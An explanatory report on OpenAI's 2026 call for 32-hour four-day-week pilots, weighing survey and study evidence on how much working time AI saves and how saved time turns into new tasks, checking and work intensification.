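# OpenAI's call for four-day workweek pilots and the evidence on AI and workloads

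## What OpenAI proposed in April 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, proposed that employers and unions try a four-day week of 32 hours with no cut in weekly pay. The phrase "four-day week" can also mean 40 hours worked over four days, but this report uses it only for the 32-hour version. OpenAI argued that artificial intelligence (AI) shortens many tasks and that workers should get a share of the time saved. Several studies published since then have found that the saved time often goes to more tasks instead. The proposal depends on five conditions, any of which can fail: AI has to save time, the savings have to add up to about a day a week, the team has to produce as much as before, the employer has to give up the hours, and the shorter week has to last.

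OpenAI proposed the pilots in a single sentence of *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page policy paper it published on 6 April 2026. The paper deals mostly with the United States. It starts from superintelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when AI assists them" (quoted in The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*). OpenAI argues that the best systems have already gone from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take hours, and that projects of several months may come next. It says this change calls for reform on the scale of the Progressive Era and the New Deal, when the United States rewrote its social contract after industrialisation. OpenAI's newsletter from the same day, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, lists eleven ideas for an open economy, including a public wealth fund and higher taxes on capital, and nine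 for a resilient society, including audits, incident reports and the containment of dangerous models. The shorter week comes under one of the eleven economic ideas, "Efficiency dividends for workers".

### The clause, part by part

The Indian broadcaster NDTV printed the clause in full. It begins with the verb "incentivise" and has no subject, so readers have had to guess who would give the incentives. TechRadar's *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week* took the clause to address governments and employers, but that would mean employers giving incentives to employers. Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits* treated it as advice to policymakers, which is likelier in a paper about public policy. Those policymakers could be in Congress, a state or a city, which have very different budgets and powers over working time.

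Employers and unions would run the trials. Where a union exists, it would presumably negotiate an agreement with the employer. Most American employees don't belong to a union, though, and the clause contains nothing about who would represent them.

OpenAI proposed "time-bound 32-hour/four-day workweek pilots with no loss in pay", but did not say how long they should last. The results of a pilot decide whether the change stays. The Decoder and Research Live both replaced the slash with "or", which would let a firm qualify with four ten-hour days. OpenAI is very unlikely to have meant this, because the clause ends with what should happen to the "reclaimed hours", and working 40 hours in four days reclaims none. "No loss in pay" presumably refers to weekly pay, not hourly pay. Someone who earns $1,000 for 40 hours makes $25 an hour, and the same $1,000 for 32 hours is $31.25 an hour. An hourly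 employee would therefore need a 25% raise to earn the same each week, while a salary would not need to change.

During the pilot the team has to "hold output and service levels constant". Output is what the team produces, such as the number of claims an insurer settles. Service levels are how quickly and reliably customers get it, including opening hours, waiting times and the share of calls answered. This condition separates OpenAI's proposal from a plain cut in hours, and it makes the proposal much harder to apply to some kinds of work. Part of a night nurse's job is to be present, and no software lets a nurse cover five nights by working four, so the hospital would have to hire more staff.

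After the pilot, the reclaimed hours become "a permanent shorter week, bankable paid time off, or both". Employees can save bankable time off and take it later. Eight hours a week over 46 working weeks comes to 368 hours, or 46 eight-hour days. The Decoder describes the shorter week as becoming permanent if productivity holds up, but the clause itself links the pilot to the conversion only with the word "then". It doesn't cover a pilot that meets its target in one department and misses it in another.

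OpenAI also didn't specify what the incentive would be, how much it would cost or which employers could claim it. It could be a tax credit, a grant or a preference in public contracts. Elsewhere in the paper, according to The Decoder, OpenAI suggests wage-linked incentives for companies that keep and train their workers, which might serve as a model. The size of the incentive needed depends heavily on how much time AI saves. If AI saves the $1,000-a-week employee eight hours a week, the employer gets the same output for the same wages, plus the price of the software, and forgoes only the extra output those hours might have yielded. If AI saves no time, somebody has to pay for the eight missing hours, which cost $200 a week, or $10,400 a year, per employee.

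The pilots would also need to measure output, which is fairly easy in a call centre and hard in a law firm or a research group. Research Live reports that OpenAI called for "clear, real-time measurement" of AI's effects on work, wages and job quality. But the purpose was to tell governments when to expand unemployment benefits and other safety nets. Statistics on regional job losses would not show whether one team had kept up its output in four days.

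### The other efficiency dividends

OpenAI calls the part of AI's productivity gains that goes to workers an "efficiency dividend", and time off is only one form of it. When AI cuts operating costs, OpenAI wants companies to put more into pensions, healthcare and childcare. NDTV also describes "benefits bonuses" tied to productivity gains, which would give workers some mix of long-term financial security and personal time. In the newsletter, OpenAI summarized the idea as better benefits, higher compensation or reduced working hours. Because these are alternatives, an employer could put the whole dividend into a pension plan, keep a 40-hour week and still follow OpenAI's advice.

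The dividends are also conditional, as benefits should improve "when routine workload declines and operating costs fall", according to the wording quoted by Research Live. Costs can fall without workload declining, for instance when a firm cuts staff and divides their tasks among the remaining employees. Much of the research from 2026 bears on whether routine workload declines where people use AI.

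OpenAI seems to have recognized this difficulty. Another of its 20 ideas would give workers a formal say in how their employer uses AI. According to The Decoder's summary of that idea, employers also should not use AI in ways that add to workloads, restrict autonomy or erode fair pay. A limit of this kind would suit the pilots, since a team could not then reach 32 hours simply by working faster, but the clause on pilots does not include one.

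### Productivity, workload and intensity

Productivity is output per hour worked, so a team that goes from 40 hours a week to 32 has to raise its productivity by 25% to keep its output constant. If its productivity stays the same, its output falls by 20%.

Suppose a clerk at an insurer settles 40 claims in a 40-hour week, one an hour. The firm brings in an AI tool that drafts the letters, and each claim now takes 48 minutes, including the time the clerk spends checking the draft. Forty claims take 32 hours. The week could then go in several directions:

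| | Hours | Claims settled | Claims per hour | Other work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | none |
| Four-day week | 32 | 40 | 1.25 | none |
| More claims | 40 | 50 | 1.25 | none |
| Task expansion | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 8 hours of fraud reports |
| Intensification | 40 | 56 | 1.40 | none |

Workload is the amount of work a person has to do. The clerk's workload stays at 40 claims in the four-day week. It rises by a quarter if the manager asks for 50 claims instead, even though the clerk goes home at the same time as before. Hours and workload can change independently, so a survey that measures only hours will miss a change in workload.

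Task expansion means taking on tasks that someone else used to do or that nobody did. Here the clerk writes fraud reports that a specialist used to write. A manager who counted only claims would conclude that the tool had saved no time and that there were no hours to give back.

Work intensification means doing more work, working faster or doing more tasks at once in each hour. At 48 minutes each, 56 claims take almost 45 hours, so the clerk can finish them in 40 hours only by hurrying, skipping breaks or working on several at once. It is less clear whether handling 50 claims counts as intensification. The tool now does the typing, but the clerk makes five decisions in the time that used to allow four, and the decisions may well be the tiring part.

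The clerk could also settle 40 claims in 32 hours without AI, by working 25% faster. Output would stay the same, and the pilot would count as a success. So a pilot of the kind OpenAI describes can show that a shorter week is feasible without showing that AI made it feasible, unless someone also records how the pace of work changed.

### Criticism and OpenAI's answer

Much of the early reaction concerned OpenAI's motives. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, quoted Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, who called OpenAI "the most interested party" in how the debate turns out but said OpenAI's paper deserved to be taken seriously as an attempt to set an agenda. Goldman also quoted Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who thought changes this large would not happen without a hard political fight and described the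 paper as "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, noted that in 2024 OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill whose audits and incident reports looked much like the ones the company now recommends.

All this is relevant to whether OpenAI will put money or lobbying behind the idea, but it has little bearing on whether a four-day week would work. Salvaggio came closer to that question when saying that there was still no solid data on how productivity gains from language models arise, who receives them, and who has to spend time checking quickly produced text and code.

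Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, criticized the clause because it would merely "incentivize" pilots, whereas the 35-hour week in the German car industry rests on binding agreements between unions and employers. Nemitz, a former European Commission official, has a point, since a binding agreement settles who gets the saved hours before anyone saves them. But it is sensible to run a trial before binding anyone, particularly when nobody knows how many hours there are to share.

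Some fairly friendly readers also found the paper vague. Soribel Feliz, a former adviser in the US Senate, told Goldman that the ideas were not wrong but that most of them had already come up in nine Senate forums on AI in 2023 and 2024. Feliz also saw no mechanism for carrying them out. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that has clashed with OpenAI over state laws, found the paper more concrete than its predecessors, but Calvin's examples were auditing, incident reporting and restrictions on certain uses of AI, none of which concern working time.

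OpenAI had already called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in its original announcement, and offered them as a starting point for others to refine, challenge or choose among. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was blunter in an Axios interview cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026): "Some will be good. Some will be bad." This seems a fair defence of a first draft, but it means the proposal's worth depends on others developing it, and Washington seemed unlikely to do so. Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, saw little appetite for AI regulation in the White House or the Republican Congress. Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, also links AI to a shorter working week, which he expects to fall to three and a half days.

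### Comments, grants and the missing pilot

OpenAI set up an email address for comments, planned discussions at a new space in Washington, and offered fellowships and research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for its models. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and had stopped taking submissions by email.

OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026) asked applicants to pick a specific proposal from the paper and "develop, evaluate, or challenge" it, generally within 6 to 12 months. It suggested research methods such as economic analysis, legal analysis, historical case studies and policy evaluation. A team could perhaps have proposed to evaluate an employer's four-day week, but the grant would have covered little of the cost of running one. If AI freed no time and the grant had to cover the missing hours at $10,400 per employee per year, $100,000 would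 pay for fewer than ten employees for a year.

On 17 August, OpenAI announced 14 winners (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). They share $1 million, an average of about $71,000 each, plus the credits. Chalfant (2026) noted in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that the American recipients come from across the political spectrum, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute to the Progressive Policy Institute.

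None of the 14 project summaries describes a trial of shorter hours. In the closest project, the Centre for European Policy Studies will draw on existing evidence to study how productivity gains from AI spread across workers, firms, sectors and countries in Europe. The Progressive Policy Institute will design a system of benefits, including retirement, health and leave, that covers people across different forms of work. That project is closer to the pension and healthcare part of the efficiency dividends than to the four-day week.

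Neither OpenAI's June update nor its August announcement named an employer or a union that had begun a pilot in response to the paper. Altman said on a podcast in July that technology had never delivered the much shorter week that was promised and that he did not expect AI to change that (Tangermann, 2026, *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to*). The funded projects run for six months, and their results are due in 2027.

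## How much working time AI saves, and whether it adds up to a day a week

A four-day week cuts hours by 20%, so a team needs 25% more output per hour to produce as much as before. For AI to make up the whole difference, it has to save each person eight hours a week, or an hour and 36 minutes on each of five days. The average saving in national surveys is far lower. But a minority of workers report saving eight hours or more, so a lot depends on whether they work in the same teams.

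### Average savings

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey about 5,000 American adults online every quarter. People who used generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) for their job in the previous week estimate how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. People who didn't use it count as saving no time. FRED, the online database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, publishes the results as the series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. AI saved 1.41% of all working hours in the last quarter of 2024 and 2.17% in the second quarter of 2026. In a 40-hour week, 2.17% is 52 minutes.

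Most people in that average did not use AI. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2% of employed adults had used it for work in the past week, so each user saved roughly 5.5% of their hours, or 2.2 hours a week. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) gave almost the same figure for users in November 2024. The comparison is rough because the economists later revised their 2024 results to account for a change in the order of the questions. Still, most of the growth in time saved since then seems to come from more people using AI rather than from each user saving more.

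Workers used AI for 6.3% of all working hours in the same quarter. Dividing the 2.17% saved by that share gives a saving of about 20 minutes per hour of work with AI. At that rate, someone on a 32-hour week would have to use AI for 24 hours to make up for the missing eight.

Eight hours is also a lenient test, because the economists ask how many extra hours people would need without AI. Someone who works 40 hours and would need 48 without AI gets 20% more done per hour. The work that used to take 40 hours now takes 33 hours and 20 minutes, slightly more than a four-day week of 32 hours. To get down to 32, the person would have to answer ten hours.

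The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that in March 2026 about 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks, such as writing or searching for information, and 70% of those had used it in the previous week. Among these recent users, 10% saved no time and 3% needed extra time. A quarter saved less than an hour, 31% saved one to two hours, 15% saved three to four, and 15% saved more than four. Recent users make up about 38.5% of all workers, so only about 6% of all workers saved more than four hours. The survey asked about the whole week's work, but CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* described the one to two hours as time off people's "assignments", which could suggest a saving on every task.

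Estimates from other countries are similar or somewhat higher. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) covers a European Central Bank (ECB) survey in 11 euro area countries, where the median user saves three hours a week, or about 7.7% of working time. Only 48.8% of workers both use AI and save time with it, so the ECB's economists put the saving across the workforce closer to 3.8%. This may be a little low, because it is based on the median, and a few very large savings would make the average higher. Suh and Oh's *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025, asking about each task separately, and found savings of 3.8% among people who had used AI in the previous week and 1.4% among all workers. Fortune (2025) reported that a Danish study using payroll records put users' savings at about 3%.

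OpenAI's estimate is higher, but it also falls short of a day. The company surveyed 9,000 workers at 100 companies about its products, and they reported saving an average of 40 to 60 minutes a day, or between three hours 20 minutes and five hours a week (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025)). Heavy users reported saving more than ten hours a week, according to Allwork.Space (2025). Companies that buy AI tools presumably have more work that suits them than companies that don't, so these figures are likely higher than they would be across all companies.

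Converted to a 40-hour week where necessary, the main estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate | Who it covers | Hours saved a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRED, spring 2026 | All US workers | 0.9 |
| Suh and Oh, mid-2025 | Korean users | 1.5 |
| FRED and The FRED Blog, spring 2026 | US users | 2.2 |
| Cyprus Mail on the ECB survey, 2026 | Median euro area user | 3 |
| Bloomberg on OpenAI's survey, 2025 | Workers at 100 companies | 3.3 to 5 |
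| Needed for a four-day week | Everyone in the team | 8 |

A few surveys have found savings of more than eight hours a week. The Miami Herald reported on one in which AI users saved roughly 11 hours a week but spent more than six hours checking the output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. Glean, a company that sells AI, sponsors the institute that published the survey. HR Dive cites research by the London School of Economics and the consulting firm Protiviti, which found that workers with AI training can save more than 11 hours a week. Both figures describe people who already use AI, and the second describes only those with training, so neither is a good estimate for a whole workforce.

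### Who saves the most

The best evidence on how the saved hours divide among workers is *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 adults across the United States conducted between 21 June and 11 August 2026. Of these, 20,275 were working, including the self-employed and gig workers. Most workers (55%) use AI less than once a month or never. A third (33%) use it at least once a month and save at least an hour a week. The remaining 12% also use it at least once a month but save less than an hour a week, or nothing.

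Only 9% of workers report saving eight hours or more, and they account for more than half of all the hours saved. The 9% figure is the most encouraging one for OpenAI's proposal in any of the broad surveys, because these workers already report saving a full day.

It is hard to reconcile with the Census Bureau's figures, however, in which only about 6% of workers saved even four hours. Both surveys found that 55% of workers had tried AI (in Lazer and colleagues' survey, 45% use it regularly and 10% had used it only once or twice), so the difference seems to be in the hours saved. Savings may have grown between March and the summer. But Lazer and colleagues also recruited people online rather than by random sampling. They weighted the answers to match the population on age, education and similar traits, but weighting can't correct for respondents who are unusually keen on AI. The true share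 is probably below 9%.

Savings rise steeply with education, income and seniority, and they differ widely between industries:

| Workers | Share who save at least an hour a week |
| --- | --- |
| Graduate degree | 59% |
| High school graduates | 20% |
| Household income of $100,000 or more | 54% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 19% |
| Information and technology | 74% |
| Banking and finance | 54% |
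| Professional services | 50% |
| Health care and social assistance | 26% |
| Hospitality or service | 20% |

Much of the education gap comes from who uses AI. About 74% of workers with a graduate degree use it at least monthly, compared with 30% of high school graduates. Among users, about 80% of those with a graduate degree and 67% of high school graduates save an hour or more, a much smaller gap. Men are also more likely than women to save at least an hour (38% compared with 27%), and workers aged 25 to 44 are more likely to save time than younger or older workers.

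Training might narrow some of these gaps. Among AI users with formal training from their employer, 83% save at least an hour, compared with 67% of users without it. But employers may well train the people whose jobs suit AI best, who would have saved more time anyway.

Seniority also matters because senior people decide whether to shorten the week. Ellis, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, wrote about a survey in which over 40% of executives said AI saved them more than eight hours a week, while two-thirds of non-management staff said it saved them under two. Managers also reported the greatest savings in the ECB survey. An executive who has gained a day could easily assume that the staff have too. If the company then cut everyone's week to 32 hours, most of the staff would have to work faster to make up the missing hours.

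The total time saved in an industry can also be small even when many people save some. In business and financial occupations, AI saved 3.2% of hours in the first quarter of 2026, according to a separate FRED series. That is more than double the share a year earlier, but only about an hour and a quarter a week.

Even people with the same job differ greatly in how much of their work they use AI for. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they used AI for. They call adoption "widespread but shallow" because more than 20% of workers use AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% do in only one out of six. The task explains just 11% of the variation in who uses AI for it. Adding the worker's identity raises this to 44%, while adding age, sex, race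 and education barely raises it.

Clerical workers use AI less than their tasks would suggest. For instance, 34% of insurance claims and policy processing clerks use it, compared with the 61% predicted from what the technology can do. Bick and colleagues suggest confidential data, compliance rules, fixed procedures and weak incentives as possible reasons. This is a problem for four-day week pilots, because a claims office would otherwise be a good place to run one, since claims are easy to count.

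### A team of ten

Suppose a team of ten people works 40 hours each. One of them saves ten hours a week with AI, three save three hours each, and six save nothing. This distribution, with one person accounting for just over half of the 19 hours saved, is close to what Lazer and colleagues found. Giving all ten people an eight-hour day off would take 80 hours a week, 61 more than the team saves.

The average saving is 1.9 hours per person, but it is unevenly spread. The first person could take all of Friday off with two hours to spare, three people could leave mid-afternoon, and six would have to stay until the end of the day. For everyone to leave a couple of hours early, the manager would have to move work from those six to the other four.

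Moving work between people would be a problem even if the total savings were large enough. Imagine another team of ten in which five people save 16 hours each a week and five save none, for an average of eight hours. The first five can finish their work in 24 hours, but the other five still need 40. They can all work 32 hours only if each person in the first group takes over eight hours of work from someone in the second.

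Moving work between colleagues can be easy, for example if all ten settle the same kind of claim, but it is much harder if the people who save time are analysts and the others answer phones or visit customers. It could also be unfair to those who save the most time, because they learned to use the tool and would be given a colleague's work in return. They might reasonably not disclose how much spare time they have. The employer could instead give the day off only to those who have saved it, but then the four-day week would go mainly to better-paid and more senior staff, and the office would still have to open on Fridays.

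Savings too small for a four-day week could still be taken as leave, because OpenAI's clause also allows bankable paid time off. The 52 minutes a week that the average American worker saves would add up to 40 hours over 46 working weeks, or five extra days of leave a year. Members of the first team of ten would each get about 11 days, if the manager could share the time out evenly. A 32-hour pilot would be the wrong way to test for savings of this size, because the team would fail to maintain its output and the employer might conclude that AI had saved nothing.

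### How self-reports can mislead

Nearly all of these numbers rest on people's own estimates, and people can be badly wrong about how long their work takes. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR had experienced programmers do real tasks from their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

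One reason may be that people confuse ease with speed. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), researchers gave 1,237 people simple mental tasks. Participants predicted that AI would make them significantly faster. It didn't, but the work felt easier. They did not make the same mistake when they imagined help from another person. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that participants expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. Simple tasks leave little time to save, and these participants were making forecasts, whereas the national surveys ask people to look back on a week of work. Still, if a week with AI feels easier, people may well remember it as shorter than it was.

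The question is also hard to answer because people have to imagine doing all the same work without AI, even though they might not have done some of it. Suppose an analyst spends one hour using AI to make a chart that would have taken seven hours by hand. The analyst can truthfully report saving six hours. But if nobody would have made the chart before AI, dropping it now frees only one hour for a day off.

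METR (2026) tried to separate gains in speed from gains in value in a survey of 349 technical workers, mainly programmers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how AI changed the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Value is the better measure for a four-day week, since an employer who holds output constant wants the same amount of useful work.

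Some errors understate the time AI saves. The highest answer in Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey is "more than 4" hours, so someone who saves five hours and someone who saves 20 give the same answer. If a small group of people accounts for most of the savings, such a survey will tend to miss part of them. The figures from Lazer and colleagues imply an average of at least 58 minutes per worker, assuming that everyone in the top group saved only eight hours and everyone else who saved time saved only one. The real average in their survey must be higher, but it would have to be several times higher to come near eight hours.

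### Chat tools and agents

The figures may also be too low because many of them describe older tools. The Danish study looked at chatbots, and Suh and Oh did their survey in mid-2025. A person using a chatbot has to read each answer and decide what to do next. An agent can work through all the steps of a task while the person does something else, which could save far more time, at least on tasks where checking the result is quick.

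METR tried to measure the change but largely failed. It began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among programmers who had also been in the first experiment and 4% less among new recruits, though both results are compatible with no effect. METR (2026) thinks the true gains were probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers had held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided anything that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand, the kind of task that could free up a day. Some participants also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they had worked on something else while the agent was running.

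Programmers already report gains large enough for a four-day week. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers in late 2025, and they reported a 50% increase in productivity, according to O'Reilly. With that increase, 40 hours of work would take less than 27. Even the lowest median in METR's survey, 1.4 times the value, would bring it under 29. But programmers in METR's first experiment overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

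For most other workers, AI was still helping with parts of tasks in the summer of 2026. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) draws on a July survey of 1,106 employed adults, from a randomly recruited panel, about ten common work tasks. Respondents saved time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53% of those where it did most or all of it. Handing over more of a task therefore seems to help, although people may also hand over the tasks that AI does best. About one in six tasks took longer than before, regardless of how much of the work AI did. Few people handed over nearly all of a task. Among those who designed software, 10% did so, and the share was below 7% for each of the other nine tasks.

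Agents may also leave some parts of the week, such as meetings, unchanged. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, November 2026) reported that frequent AI users spend less time searching and writing, but that most see no change in how much they collaborate.

The share of American working hours that AI saves has grown by about half a percentage point a year since late 2024. At that rate, it would take some 45 years to reach the 25% that a four-day week requires on this measure. This isn't a forecast, because better agents could speed up the growth a lot. Bick and colleagues also found signs that people who learn to use AI for one task go on to use it for others. Workers perform 4.7 tasks on average, and those who had used AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users with similar jobs. Some workplaces may not have to wait for the national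 average to get there. A software team whose members all use agents and can take over one another's work might be able to save 80 hours a week between ten people, or a day each, long before a hospital or a hotel could.

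## How saved time fills with new tasks and checking

When AI shortens a task, the person doing it is still at work, usually with plenty of other things to do. For a four-day week, what that person does next matters as much as the size of the saving. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying this at an American technology company. Harvard Business Review published their article, *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, in February 2026. (The magazine belongs to Harvard, but the study is Berkeley's.)

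### Eight months in one company

The company had about 200 employees. Ranganathan and Ye observed the staff on site two days a week between April and December 2025 and conducted about 40 interviews with people in engineering, product, design and operations, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*. The company paid for AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them. Many of the people who chose to use the tools ended up with more work.

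Some of the extra work was outside employees' usual jobs. Product managers and designers started writing code, and people across the company attempted tasks they would previously have put off or passed to someone else. AI makes such tasks easy to start. A designer who wants a small change to a web page can ask AI for the code instead of waiting for an engineer, and the change may take only 20 minutes. But before AI, the engineer would have spent that time, so the designer now loses 20 minutes of whatever time AI has saved on design.

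Work also spread into time that used to be free. People sent prompts during lunch, or just before leaving their desks so that an answer would be waiting when they came back, and some of this went on into the evening. A prompt takes a minute and barely feels like work, but someone who spends lunch reading AI's answers has lost the break, even if the day ends at the usual time. The workday may also get longer. *'The goal can't simply be AI usage'* (Moore, 2026) covered a report that people using AI work up to 90 minutes extra a day.

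People also did more things at once. An engineer might write one version of some code by hand while AI wrote another, or run several agents on different jobs. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of the users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, manage three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. With three agents running, one will often have just finished and need checking and a new instruction, so the user may not get half an hour off even if each agent runs for that long.

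Finally, people got extra work from their colleagues' use of AI. Engineers spent time reviewing and correcting code from non-programmers, often as an informal favour. The designer's 20 minutes might create another ten minutes of work for an engineer, which neither of them would think to subtract in a survey about how much time AI saves.

Ranganathan and Ye could see things that a survey would miss, such as a prompt sent at lunch, which few people would remember to report. But they had no similar company without AI for comparison, so they can't say how much of the extra work AI caused. A technology company of this size may add work every year as it grows, and the eight months may have included an unusually busy stretch. They were on site two days a week, so they presumably learned about evening work mostly from interviews. Writing, Rhetoric, and AI (2026), a course website at Eastern Michigan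 University, describes the research as ongoing, so the findings may change.

Extra work is also easy to find at the company, because there is always another feature to build and staff can build it without waiting for a customer to ask. A claims clerk can only settle the claims that come in, so the same time saving might lead to less new work in a claims office, unless a manager finds other tasks for the clerks.

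For OpenAI's proposal, it matters even more that the staff presumably had no promise of a day off. Someone who gets only an empty afternoon for finishing early might reasonably spend it trying out a coding task. In a four-day-week pilot, the same person would have a good reason not to. The study is therefore good evidence of what happens when nobody has decided how to use the saved time, but much weaker evidence about a team that has agreed to end its week on Thursday.

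### Tasks from other people's jobs

OpenAI has studied the first of these habits, doing other people's kinds of work, on a much larger scale, though it has an obvious interest in showing that people keep finding new uses for ChatGPT. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) analysed more than 800,000 work-related messages from American users whose companies had business accounts. ChatGPT matched each message to a work activity in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and the paper compared that activity with the job the user had given at sign-up.

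Most messages (61.5%) concerned generic work such as writing emails. Another 21.8% concerned the user's own occupation and 16.8% concerned someone else's. Other people's occupations therefore made up 43.5% of the non-generic messages. This share was 77% in customer experience, 75% in design and 69% in human resources. Chin and Richmond give the example of a salesperson who used to hand customer data to an analyst and can now explore it alone.

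The 43.5% figure is a share of messages, so it doesn't mean that people spend almost half their time on other people's jobs. The messages it counts make up about one in six of all work messages. The split is also uncertain, since Bick and colleagues found that measures based on chat logs tend to put too many chats into generic activities. Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026) pointed out that the data can't separate new tasks from duties people already had. For example, a marketer in a company of five was probably already fixing the website before using AI. Consistent with this, 18.9% of typical users' messages in workspaces of two to five accounts were about other occupations' work, compared with 16.3% in workspaces of more than 100. Chin and Richmond suggest that people in small firms turn to AI because they have no specialist to ask.

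TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT* also noted that the messages don't show whether anyone used the results or had an expert review them. A salesperson may have asked for an analysis, found it useless and then sent the data to an analyst.

In September 2026, OpenAI examined whether people go back to tasks from outside their occupations, using more than 1.5 million messages from April to July. It concluded in *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) that these tasks become a regular part of how people use AI, and that jobs could broaden while their titles stay the same. The Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社) reported the main figures in *OpenAI最新研究：打工“牛马”用上AI 工作不知不觉变多了？* (2026).

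OpenAI followed about 6,200 workers for four months. Previously tried tasks from other occupations made up 13.1% of their AI work in April, 20.5% in May, 24.0% in June and 25.9% in July. Some of this growth may come from the way OpenAI counted. If someone occasionally does the same five outside tasks, few of them will count as previously tried in the first month and nearly all will by the fourth, even if the person's habits haven't changed. The monthly increases of 7.4, 3.5 and 1.9 percentage points fit that explanation fairly well, although they would also fit a real habit that was levelling off.

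Comparing workers is more informative. Of those who used AI for a particular outside task one month, 23.6% used it for the same task the next month, compared with 8.4% of similar workers who hadn't. Trying the task therefore led at most about 15 in 100 people to repeat it, and probably fewer, because people who try a task are likely to need it more than people who don't. About 76 in 100 didn't repeat the task the next month, though some may return to it later, for instance if it is a quarterly budget.

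Having a colleague who used AI for the task made little difference to whether workers started using it themselves. In workplaces where someone already did, 3.1% of the others started the next month, compared with 2.5% elsewhere.

The tasks themselves differ far more:

| Task, after a first use | Share using AI for it again the next month |
| --- | --- |
| Communicating with customers | 54.1% |
| Writing advertising or promotional copy | 44.2% |
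| Creating marketing materials | 37.3% |
| Explaining financial information to customers | 15.0% |
| Presenting business information | 14.9% |
| Legal research | 9.9% |

People mostly return to tasks where a mistake does little harm. A weak advertisement does less damage than a wrong reading of a contract can, so somebody who tries legal research may well leave it to a lawyer. But the tasks at the top of the list are also the least likely to be new to the people doing them. Plenty of people talk to customers without working in customer service, and anyone who classifies tasks with a database of occupations will count each of them as crossing an occupational boundary.

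### Moving a task and adding one

Whether task expansion uses up a team's saved time depends on where the task came from. Suppose a fraud specialist at an insurer takes an hour to write a report. A claims clerk with an AI tool starts writing the reports instead, at 40 minutes each, and the specialist spends 15 minutes checking each one. Each report now takes the team 55 minutes, which saves five minutes. But if half the reports have an error that takes the specialist another 20 minutes to fix, the average rises to 65 minutes, longer than the specialist took alone.

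Even in the worse case, the specialist gains 35 minutes per report. This could be quite valuable to a team trying to work four days if, as in the teams of ten, the saved time is spread unevenly. If the clerk has hours to spare and the specialist has none, handing over the reports brings both closer to 32 hours. OpenAI's findings are encouraging here because people who can do parts of one another's jobs can also share the time they save.

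If nobody wrote fraud reports before, the same 65 minutes are all extra work. The reports could be well worth having, because the insurer may catch more fraud, but they don't bring anyone closer to a day off. Ranganathan and Ye found people both taking over work that others used to do and starting work that had been waiting for years or that nobody had planned. OpenAI's data can't be used to separate the two, because a message about a fraud report looks the same whether someone else used to write the report or nobody did.

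A pilot could fairly easily separate new work from existing work if the team listed what it produces and who does it before the pilot starts. Any later work that isn't on the list is new, and the team can decide whether it is worth working part of Friday to do it. Without the list, it would be hard to apply "hold output constant" to a team that now produces different things.

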